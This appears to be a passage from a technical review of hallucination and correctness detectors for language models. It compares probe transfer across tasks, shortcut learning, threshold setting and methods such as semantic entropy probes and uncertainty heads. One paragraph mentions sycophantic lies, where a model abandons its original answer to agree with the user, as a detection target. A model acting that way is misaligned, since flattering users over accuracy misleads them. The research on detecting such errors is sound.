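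Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets most weights to zero. These probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones, but probes for different tasks used almost entirely different components of the hidden state. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their components, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%.

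The word "orthogonal" in the title overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden state, would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.2 would suggest some overlap. The sparse probes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when several components contain the same information, their sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different components to detect the same signal.

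A more basic problem with plain cosine similarity is that it weights all components equally, even those that hardly vary. For example, if a hidden state has two components with variances of 1 and 0.01, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank answers in much the same way, because the second component barely changes from one answer to the next. Yet their cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite directions. Weighting each component by its variance gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83.

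Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the general form of this correction, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu)·√(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. On true and false statements given to Llama 3.3 70B, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other models and tasks. The plain cosine accounted for as little as 6% of the variation on a group of general language tasks.

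They also derived why the relationship is so close. If a probe's scores follow a bell curve among right answers and another among wrong ones,

AUROC = Φ(g/√2),

where g is the gap between the two average scores divided by their typical spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.92. A probe fails on a new task when right and wrong answers no longer differ much along its direction, relative to everything else that varies there. The corrected similarity is almost a restatement of this gap, and computing it requires a probe trained on the new task, so it can't warn an operator who has no labels.

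Azizian and colleagues found stronger evidence by training on mixtures of tasks. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on a seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. The researchers then combined the weight vectors of probes trained separately on each of the six, using labels from the seventh dataset to decide how much of each to include. This combination also did worse than probes trained on the seventh, so part of the useful direction could not be built from the six vectors. A more complex verifier, with 16 small networks and a gate that chose among them for each input, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

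However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets performed close to the level of the seven specialised ones, and adding up the seven weight vectors worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues argue that adding them would have caused interference if the directions had overlapped. But only opposing directions would interfere, while similar ones would reinforce each other. The result therefore shows that the directions don't oppose each other, but not how much they overlap.

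Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained on all their tasks together, but drew the opposite conclusion. Their probes transferred well among five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the tasks did well on every one, including sycophantic lies. The researchers infer that general and task-specific signals coexist, and that a failure to transfer doesn't prove the general signal is missing.

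Joint training alone can't show that a probe has found a shared signal, because a probe that works on many tasks may combine several separate ones. If hidden states vary along one direction only for trivia and along another only for mathematics, a probe that sums the two directions works on both tasks and on nothing else. The transfer among the five kinds of statement is better evidence of a shared signal, since each probe was trained on only one kind. Separate signals could still explain the jointly trained probe's result on sycophantic lies.

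In a test that avoids this objection, Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. For five instruction-tuned models, the probes' average AUROC across science questions, common-sense questions and claims to verify was 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 after training on TruthfulQA alone. For three GPT-2 models, the gain was 0.05 or less. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* had likewise suggested that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models.

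Azizian and colleagues found little benefit even though their models were about as capable as the five that improved, so capability can't explain the difference in results. Cho and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers and included mathematics. Either difference could matter, and no experiment has varied them separately.

The direction a probe learns can depend on the prompt as well as the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without a preceding question asking whether the statement is correct. For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, although the statements and labels were identical. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A low cosine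 similarity between two tasks' directions might therefore partly reflect differences in their prompts.

### What failed transfer does to a threshold

Azizian and colleagues also tested whether a cautious threshold could make up for poor transfer. They wanted the system to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. Conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee, chooses a threshold τ from graded answers so that

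P(score > τ | answer is wrong) ≤ 0.3.

The guarantee holds only if new wrong answers statistically resemble the old ones. A variant for multiple tasks allows for differences between tasks and sets stricter thresholds. The table gives averages over the seven held-out tasks. It also gives the 80th percentile of the share of wrong answers accepted, which one result in five exceeded.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted |
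|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Ordinary conformal prediction met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version was much safer, but it rejected about three quarters of the right answers. When the probe no longer reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones, a stricter threshold cannot fix the ranking, so the operator can only make the system safer by accepting fewer answers.

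### Shortcuts

Verifiers may also fail because they learn shortcuts, which are features that predict correctness in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. A shortcut makes a verifier look good on familiar questions but causes concept shift on new ones.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a simple shortcut in RAGTruth, a dataset that combines question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data (data-to-text). For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the data-to-text outputs contained unsupported claims, compared with 52% of answers and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text output and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's network scored 0.70, and two versions of ReDeEP, a detector designed for this kind of data, scored 0.73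 and 0.75.

Within any one task, the rule is no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The weaker version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe that recognised data-to-text prompts perfectly from the hidden states, so any detector that used those states could have used the shortcut.

The availability of a shortcut doesn't prove that a detector relies on it. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 within the three tasks, so they could find something beyond the task type, but it did not transfer. Probes trained on one task and tested on another scored 0.45 to 0.56. Detectors trained on all of RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD scored 0.48 to 0.55.

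In benchmarks that supply ready-made right and wrong answers, the wording helps reveal which answers are right. *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval's answer pairs for a score that only compares texts. This score accounted for 81% of the variation in detectors' results across the four datasets of this kind that the paper examined, compared with 8% on two datasets of freely written answers.

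In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length also did better than two trained probes on pooled reasoning traces in all 20 runs. The probes did not necessarily use length, but without this comparison, a developer could have thought they were more useful than a simple word count.

Shortcuts such as answer length and style don't fully explain how well probes predict correctness. Cho and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, and that balancing the answers by length only slightly reduced their probes' performance. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia using hidden states from before the model had written anything, so the probes couldn't use the answer's length or style. They still predicted success on a range of other knowledge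 datasets, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes may have learned to recognise obscure subjects, which would be a useful cue on most factual questions.

### Labels that the answer alone cannot predict

Bhandari and colleagues tested the shortcut explanation more directly by changing the labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and discard duplicates.
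2. Mark each answer right or wrong by approximate matching with the reference.
3. Make two copies of each question and answer, adding the word "True" to one and "False" to the other.
4. Label a copy 1 if the added word is the right verdict on the answer, and 0 if it is not.
5. Drop examples until the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False" are equally common.
6. Train a small network to predict the label from the hidden state at the added word.

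A right answer followed by "True" gets a 1, and the same answer followed by "False" gets a 0. For wrong answers it is the other way round. Every answer therefore has one label of each kind, so

P(label = 1 | question, answer) = 0.5,

and a probe that looks only at the answer's length, style or subject can do no better than chance. The added word is just as uninformative by itself.

The table compares this probe with an ordinary one, which predicts correctness from the hidden state at the end of the answer. Both were trained only on TriviaQA. For HaluEval, the models wrote their own answers, so the shortcut in its ready-made pairs doesn't apply. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things. The last column gives results for linear discriminant analysis, a linear probe trained on the balanced labels. All figures are AUROC.

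| Model and test dataset | Ordinary labels, network | Balanced labels, network | Balanced labels, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Probes trained on balanced labels scored higher in five of the six tests, although those trained on ordinary labels had scored slightly higher for Gemma and clearly higher for Llama on TriviaQA itself. A probe that relies on shortcuts should show this second pattern, scoring higher on familiar questions and lower on new ones.

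But the two probes are also applied to different tokens. By the time the model reaches the added word, it has processed a proposed verdict, which may bring out information about correctness regardless of the labels. Position clearly matters, because when Bhandari and colleagues applied the balanced probes at the end of the answer instead, Gemma's had an AUROC of 0.70 on TriviaQA, but those for the other two models did no better than chance. They propose training an ordinary probe at the added word, which would separate the effect of position from that of the labels, but did not run this experiment.

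The AUROCs also measure slightly different things, because one probe predicts whether a verdict is right and the other predicts whether an answer is right. Some of the test sets differ in size as well, so small gaps between the AUROCs in the table mean little.

Even with balanced labels, a verifier can also use shortcuts that combine the answer with the added word, such as matching "True" with short answers. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network might do this. A linear probe cannot combine two separate signals in this way, so its results, from 0.56 to 0.70, are harder to attribute to a shortcut. A shortcut is still possible, because the language model could have combined the signals before they reached the probe.

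PopQA also shows that several kinds of shift can occur together. The models often asked for clarification instead of answering when a name was ambiguous. Llama did so in 21.7% of its PopQA responses, Qwen in 15.6% and Gemma in 4.0%, compared with at most 1.4% on TriviaQA. The grader marked all of these responses as wrong. This kind of response was therefore rare in the probes' training data, and its label had little to do with factual error. Llama asked for clarification most often but had the best transfer to PopQA, so these requests can't be the main reason for the differences between models.

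Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models encode a transferable signal of correctness. Their experiments don't test whether balanced labels would help a probe transfer from trivia to mathematics.

### Missing knowledge

A verifier may also fail because it doesn't know enough about the new subject. The experiments in which one model predicted another's errors suggest that a verifier's knowledge matters more than its relation to the primary system. A verifier that knows no tax law can learn that long answers about tax tend to be wrong, but not which deductions are allowed. Similarly, a probe can't predict correctness on the new questions, whatever direction it uses, if the model's hidden states contain no usable signal of it.

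Retraining the probe on the new questions can show whether the model lacks a usable signal of correctness there or the old probe missed it. Poulis and colleagues found clear examples of both in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the old probe had missed the signal. For equations that require three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59 under one of the prompts. The harder statements are also longer, which Poulis and colleagues acknowledge may contribute to the lower scores.

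In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested probes on true and false statements that they had altered by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranging the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes throughout, so an outdated direction could not explain the results. On the original statements, most of them simple facts, Llama 3.1 8B's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as the model assigned the text lower probability, and the decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form. Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on the text's probability would predict, though machine translation may also have changed the meaning of some statements.

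Negation was an exception, because training on negated statements fixed the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained on affirmative statements, had failed on negated ones, but Haller and colleagues' probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals after training on negated statements too. The model evidently represented true and false negations differently, and the earlier probes had learned the wrong direction.

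A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the signal is missing, because the new probe may have had too little data. *PARALLAX* tested 22 detection methods on RAGTruth and found none significantly better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.57. It used 500 examples, 400 of them for training. Rathmayr and colleagues did far better with 15,090 training examples from the same dataset. The two studies differ in other ways too, but 400 examples are very few for hidden states with thousands of components.

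### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions, provided that the retrained verifier has enough data:

| Test | Separate signals | Shortcuts | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on graded answers from the new source | Score recovers | Score recovers, perhaps through new shortcuts | Score stays low |
| Remove the suspected shortcut from the training data | Transfer stays poor | Transfer improves, and the score on familiar questions may fall | Transfer stays poor |
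| Train on several sources and test on another | Little improvement | Improvement, if the sources have different shortcuts | Little improvement |
| Give the verifier a document with the missing facts | Little improvement | Little improvement | Score rises |

Retraining a probe on the new dataset usually works. Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on each dataset still had useful scores where transferred probes did not. This is evidence against missing knowledge as the main cause of failure in their tests, but it doesn't show whether the retrained probes found a separate signal of truth or a shortcut. In Cho and colleagues' tests, probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval. A probe retrained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. Cho and colleagues describe the failure as "one of orientation, not of absence".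 However, a score that only compares texts reaches 0.98 on HaluEval's ready-made pairs, so the retrained probe may have learned their wording instead of a second signal of truth.

A developer can guard against this by retraining the probe on the primary system's own answers and comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, matched for length. Task type and question difficulty are then the same within each pair. If the retrained probe still does well and the old one doesn't, separate signals are the more likely explanation.

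The answer may also depend on which sources of questions are compared. Probes often transfer between sets of factual questions, and removing shortcuts seems to help. The evidence for separate signals is stronger between trivia and mathematics, though Azizian and colleagues did not balance their labels against shortcuts. Applying Bhandari and colleagues' labels to Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets, with an ordinary probe at the same token for comparison, would test both explanations on the same answers.

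## Ways to make a verifier transfer better

Retraining the verifier on graded answers from the new domain is the most dependable way to improve transfer, but developers often have none. Some other methods change only how developers train the verifier and need no data from the new domain. Others use ungraded questions from the new domain or a small number of graded answers. Many of the reported gains shrink when researchers add a simple control.

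The easiest remedy is to read a different layer. Stacey and colleagues found an advantage for middle layers, and Poulis and colleagues found a similar pattern in probes that separate true statements from false ones. Their probes were nearly perfect on simple affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled both kinds. Testing only on affirmative statements would not have revealed the problem with the early layers.

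### Training on many datasets

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues improved a random forest by adding a second dataset to its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, took the idea much further and trained probes on 41 datasets. They were looking for a single hyperplane, a flat boundary that separates right answers from wrong ones whatever the task. Their procedure had four steps:

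1. Collect up to 800 right and wrong answers from each dataset, covering 14 kinds of task.
2. Train a small probe on the output of each of LLaMA-2 7B's 1,024 attention heads, at the last token.
3. For each dataset, keep the one or two heads whose probes did best on validation answers.
4. Join the outputs of the chosen heads and fit one linear probe to them.

They fitted the final probe either by logistic regression or by subtracting the average input for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They tested it on eight datasets from three kinds of task absent from the training data: factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Guessing would give 50%.

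| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA alone | 54.4% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |
| Probe trained on 41 datasets, logistic regression | 69.2% |
| Probe trained on 41 datasets, difference in averages | 70.5% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on 41 datasets | 77.7% |
| Logistic regression, with the test datasets' own training data added | 79.1% |

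Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) argues that collecting so many datasets is still expensive, even if each supplies only a few examples. It proposes adding task-independent features to the hidden states instead.

A bigger concern is that most of the wrong answers were not LLaMA's own mistakes. For multiple-choice questions, Liu and colleagues picked a wrong option at random, and for most other datasets they had GPT-4 Turbo write a convincing false answer. A probe could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's style, which would also help it on other datasets made the same way. This makes the summarisation results look suspicious. Adding the test datasets' own training data raised the accuracy of logistic regression by 15 and 26 points on the two sets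 of summaries, but by only 3 to 6 points on the factual questions. The fine-tuned model reached 99% on one set of summaries, which fact-checking alone probably doesn't explain.

Style probably can't explain the whole result. The sentence-completion datasets include their own wrong endings, and on those datasets the two probes averaged 66% and 68%, compared with 60% for the better untrained method.

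Later experiments also showed that variety can help, but the size of the benefit differed. Stacey and colleagues kept the training set at 1,800 answers, so the amount of data couldn't explain their results. Probes trained on nine varied datasets transferred better than probes trained on a single question-answering dataset when answers were short, but not when they were long. Cho and colleagues found large gains from joint training, whereas Azizian and colleagues found that mixing tasks helped little.

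The primary system's training may also affect transfer. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred between ordinary true or false statements and sycophantic lies much better in base models than in the chat models made from them.

### Pooling sources and dropping features

Jafar and colleagues added controls that most earlier studies of pooling lacked. Their probes predict errors before the model answers, using 2,560 numbers from one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Moving a probe to another dataset in the same group lowered the average AUROC from 0.624 to 0.558 for the nine medical datasets and from 0.759 to 0.709 for the five reading-comprehension datasets.

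Training on every dataset in the group except the one being tested raised these figures to 0.627 and 0.763, about the same as for probes trained on the target dataset itself. But the pooled medical probes had eight times as much training data as the single-source ones, and the pooled reading probes had four times as much. The study didn't compare pooled and single-source probes trained on equal amounts of data, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

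The next step was to discard most of the 2,560 features. One way to choose which to keep is the F statistic, which compares a feature's average among right answers (m₁) with its average among wrong ones (m₀):

F = [n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)] · (m₁ − m₀)² / s²,

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of answers in the two groups and s² is the feature's variance within them. A ranking called Pooled F computes this from all the training sources together. Stable F computes it separately in each source, then divides the average by the standard deviation across sources, which favours features that are about equally informative everywhere.

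| Input to the pooled probe | Medical AUROC | Reading AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,560 features | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| Best 250 by Stable F | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| Best 250 by Pooled F | 0.657 | 0.807 |
| Random 250, average of ten draws | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| 250 principal components | 0.641 | 0.778 |
| All 2,560, different training method | 0.691 | 0.795 |

Stable F was the better ranking on medical questions (0.689), and Pooled F was better on reading comprehension (0.807). Each did worse than random features on the other group of datasets, so a developer choosing one in advance could not have expected both gains. The better ranking beat random features by only 0.012 on medical questions and 0.018 on reading comprehension, and both 95% intervals include zero. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using fewer features, regardless of which ones are kept.

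With roughly 1,300 to 2,600 training answers and 2,560 features, a probe can easily overfit to incidental patterns in its training sources. A stronger penalty on large weights might solve this problem without discarding any features. Tuning selected the strongest available penalty for all 14 full-size probes, so the best penalty may be stronger than any that Jafar and colleagues tried.

The last row of the table also suggests that overfitting was the problem. It comes from a test of risk extrapolation, a method meant to make a probe work equally well on every source by minimising

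average loss over sources + β · (variance of the loss between sources).

With β tuned, the AUROCs were 0.669 and 0.790, well above those of the ordinary pooled probe. But the same training program did even better with β set to zero, which removes the variance penalty. The gain over the pooled probe came from limiting the size of each update and stopping training early.

Favoring features that behave consistently did not help either. Only 11% of the features chosen by Stable F had the same direction in all eight medical training sources. A ranking that favored features with a consistent direction raised this share to 58%, but the resulting AUROC was 0.677, the same as with random features.

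Cutting features can also hurt. Bhandari and colleagues, whose probes used balanced labels, compressed Gemma 2 2B's hidden states to the directions in which the TriviaQA training data varied most. Going from 2,304 dimensions to 64 lowered AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.72 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.73 on HaluEval. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.58, and with 16 dimensions the probe was no longer significantly better than chance. They had 643,000 training examples, or about 280 per dimension, compared with about one per dimension for the Gemma 3 probes, so overfitting was a much smaller risk and reducing the input had less benefit. A developer should choose the number of features using a source that the probe hasn't trained on, because 64 dimensions would have seemed nearly enough on TriviaQA alone.

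No method in the Gemma 3 study raised transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension above chance, even though the probes had trained on every dataset in one of the two groups. Selecting features made the averages slightly worse. The groups differ in topic, grader and whether the model sees a passage, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. The study also covers only one small model and one layer, and three of its medical test sets contain ten errors or fewer.

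### Pretrained uncertainty heads

Another option is to download a pre-trained verifier. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) released verifiers called uncertainty heads for several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each head is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters that runs alongside the unchanged language model and adds about 5% to the running time. It scores individual claims within a long answer.

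The head's inputs are the probabilities of the likeliest tokens and the attention from each token to the few tokens before it. Shelmanov and colleagues avoided hidden states because they contain a lot of information about the subject matter, which makes overfitting more likely. In their tests, heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while heads that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting.

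The main head was trained on biographies written by Mistral 7B. GPT-4o split the biographies into claims and labeled them, which cost about $100 for 3,300 prompts. The test measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks false claims above true ones. A random ranking gets a score equal to the share of claims that are false, so 0.4 is good if 10% are false and poor if 40% are.

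| Method | Biographies | Average of seven other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Best untrained score | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The other subjects included cities, films, books and historical events. A head trained on English biographies that Gemma 2 9B generated also beat the untrained scores in Russian, Chinese and German.

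The gains are real, but the domain shifts were fairly small. Every prompt asked for an encyclopedia-style account of something well known, and GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test claims. Adding the other subjects, except the one being tested, to the training data improved the score by at most 0.02. Shelmanov and colleagues take this as a sign that more varied data could help further, but it could equally mean that the added subjects were too similar to biographies to teach the head much. They acknowledge that the heads work best on subjects they were trained on.

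When Stacey and colleagues trained heads of the same design for ProbeDrift, the results were much worse. On short answers from Llama, the one-layer version matched the simple middle-layer probe on its training source, with a PRR of 0.63. After training on nine other datasets, it scored 0.17, compared with 0.46 for the simple probe and 0.57 for maximum probability. Stacey and colleagues trained their own heads on 1,800 examples and scored whole answers instead of claims, so this doesn't test the released heads, but it is evidence against the idea that attention features make a verifier robust. In a separate comparison, the same small network was trained on a different task with each type of input, and it scored 0.25 with hidden states from the middle layer and 0.13 with attention to the previous token.

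### Aligning feature statistics

An operator who has logged some questions from the new source can use them before anyone grades an answer. One method, called CORAL, reshapes the training data so that its features vary and correlate in the same way as those of the new questions. If C_S is the covariance matrix of the training features and C_T that of the new ones, each training example x, written as a row, becomes

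x′ = x · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2).

The first factor removes the old correlations and the second adds the new ones. With a single feature, this means multiplying it by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The developer then trains the probe on the reshaped examples with their original labels.

Jafar and colleagues tried this with 97 to 99 ungraded questions from each target dataset, none of which were in the test set. For the medical probes that used Pooled F, average AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.691. Nearly all of this gain came from MedRedQA, a set of patients' questions from an online forum. AUROC on MedRedQA rose from 0.54 to 0.82, but its test set contains only eight errors. The average change over the other eight medical datasets was 0.004, and AUROC on one of them, AfriMed-QA, fell by 0.08. Average precision, which depends more on the answers flagged first, fell slightly overall,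 from 0.440 to 0.427.

CORAL raised average AUROC by only 0.008 for the probes that used Stable F, and lowered it on reading comprehension by 0.013 to 0.014. One likely difficulty is that a covariance matrix for 250 features has 31,375 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from 97 questions. The method also can't correct a concept shift, because matching the spread of the features doesn't change how they relate to correctness.

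### Training on agreement instead of correctness

A developer can also train a probe without any graded answers by having it predict whether the primary system would give consistent answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did this as follows:

1. Let the model answer each question once and save a hidden state.
2. Sample ten more answers and group those that mean the same thing, using a model that checks whether each answer implies the other.
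3. Compute the semantic entropy, −Σ pₖ·ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the ten answers in group k.
4. Split the questions into high and low entropy at the point that makes the values within each half as similar as possible.
5. Train a logistic regression to predict the half from the saved hidden state.

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they form groups of six, three and one, it is 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Sampling is needed only for training. Once trained, the probe needs a single answer, or just the question if it reads the hidden state before the answer begins.

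Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with ordinary probes trained on correctness, using four sets of mostly factual questions. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average difference in AUROC ranged from −0.020 to 0.028 across six combinations of model and answer length. Training on ungraded questions thus worked about as well as training on graded answers, which is encouraging for an operator with plenty of ungraded questions from a new source.

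On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes scored higher than the probes trained on correctness in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. They were still less accurate than sampling ten answers to each new question and computing the entropy directly. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on a fallible grader. A probe trained on correctness may also learn which subjects the model knows well, which helps little on other subjects.

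Adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question tested whether the probe responds to uncertainty. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The entropy predicted by the probe also fell, although the probe had never trained on questions with passages. But the probe can still use shortcuts. One of the four datasets, BioASQ, has many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for answers to differ, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising such questions. The probe's advantage over ordinary probes on new tasks was especially large on BioASQ.

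Like sampling, an entropy probe misses mistakes that the question-answering system repeats across samples, because its training labels mark those questions as safe. ProbeDrift's main comparison doesn't include entropy probes, so it is unclear whether their advantage would hold when moving from trivia to long answers.

Most of the compute used in training goes to sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. The method is meant to reduce the compute needed for live detection, but it could presumably also supply training labels.

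### Falling back on the maximum-probability score

Instead of improving the probe on unfamiliar answers, an operator can rely on it less. Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off combines a middle-layer probe with the maximum-probability score and shifts the weight towards the latter as answers move away from the training data. It measures how far by the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

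where h is the answer's hidden state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data. A given step counts for more in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

The method ranks the new answer's distance among those of the N training answers, counting from the closest. If the rank is r, then R = r/(N + 1). Maximum probability gets a weight of R + 0.5 when R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The probe gets the remaining weight. For example, when R = 0.2, maximum probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe gets 0.3.

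The formula gives the probe little weight, even for answers from the familiar source. If new answers from that source lie at the same distances as the training answers, the probe gets zero weight for half of them and an average weight of only one eighth across all of them. The table gives PRR.

| Score | Own source | Nine other datasets | Three larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short answers: probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
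| Maximum probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, short answers: probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Maximum probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama, long answers: probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Maximum probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

On short answers, the hybrid beat both of its parts on familiar questions. Under the larger shifts, it became identical to the maximum-probability score. This protects the operator if the probe fails, but it is no improvement on a score that needs no training. In the intermediate case, the hybrid improved results for Llama and slightly worsened them for Gemma. Stacey and colleagues also used SciQ, one of the three short-answer test sets, to choose between two versions of the formula, so these averages may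 be slightly optimistic.

On long answers, the fallback is no better than chance, and the hybrid does much worse than the probe alone on the probe's source domain. For Gemma, PRR on long answers from that domain dropped from 0.32 with the probe to 0.03 with the hybrid.

The method also needs a change before a live service can use it. The probe and the maximum-probability score are on different scales, so the method first replaces each score with its rank within the whole test set, but a live service has to score each answer before it has seen the later ones. It could rank new scores against a stored batch of earlier answers, but Stacey and colleagues didn't test that, and a batch from the old source might give misleading ranks for answers from the new one.

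The method also assumes, plausibly, that a probe gets worse as its inputs become less familiar. Jafar and colleagues found little sign of this across their nine medical datasets. Their measure of distance, which differs from this method's, had a correlation of only 0.25 with the loss in AUROC (p = 0.52). Nine datasets are too few to rule out a stronger relationship.

### Adding a few graded answers

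Adding a small number of graded answers from the new source helped little in one experiment. Jafar and colleagues added between 1 and 50 of these answers to the pooled medical training data and weighted them so that together they counted as much as all the other answers. This version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.619 with no answers from the new source, between 0.604 and 0.615 with 1 to 10, and 0.641 with 50. The probe with 250 random features did better, at 0.677, without any graded answers from the new source.

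The initial drop is partly due to the weighting, which made a single added answer count as much as thousands of others. Errors are also scarce in some of the datasets. Where the model is wrong 6% of the time, a random sample of ten graded answers has about a 50% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 50 contains three on average. The probe in this experiment used all 2,560 features, so a few target labels may help more with a probe that uses fewer.

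Even a few hundred graded target answers didn't guarantee an advantage. Probes trained only on about 420 target answers each did no better on average than pooled probes trained without any. However, the target-only probes used all 2,560 features and might have done better with fewer. Stacey and colleagues used 1,800 target answers, and this was the only approach that clearly worked on long answers.

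Small graded samples are more useful for correcting probabilities than for learning a new ranking. A calibration curve has only a few parameters to estimate, whereas a linear probe on Gemma 3 has 2,560 weights. Xiao and colleagues used about 700 graded answers to remove most of their verifier's calibration error on trivia, although its ranking there was already good.

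## Choosing a verifier, setting its threshold and monitoring it

Four questions settle most of the choice of a verifier.

1. How much of the primary system can the developer see? With access to its text alone, the developer can sample several answers, ask another model, or train a verifier that reads text. Token probabilities add the maximum-probability score and small classifiers built on it. Access to the weights adds probes.
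2. How many graded answers can the developer get from the questions users will ask? If the number is below a few hundred, it is better to use an untrained score and spend the labels on its threshold. One or two thousand can support a probe or adapters in a language model, and adapters keep improving with several thousand more.
3. How varied will the questions be? A trained verifier suits a service whose questions come from a few known sources. For short answers to unfamiliar questions, the maximum-probability score is the safer default. For long ones, ProbeDrift found no good untrained score, so the developer has to grade answers from the new source or pass them to people.
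4. What does a wrong answer cost, compared with an abstention?

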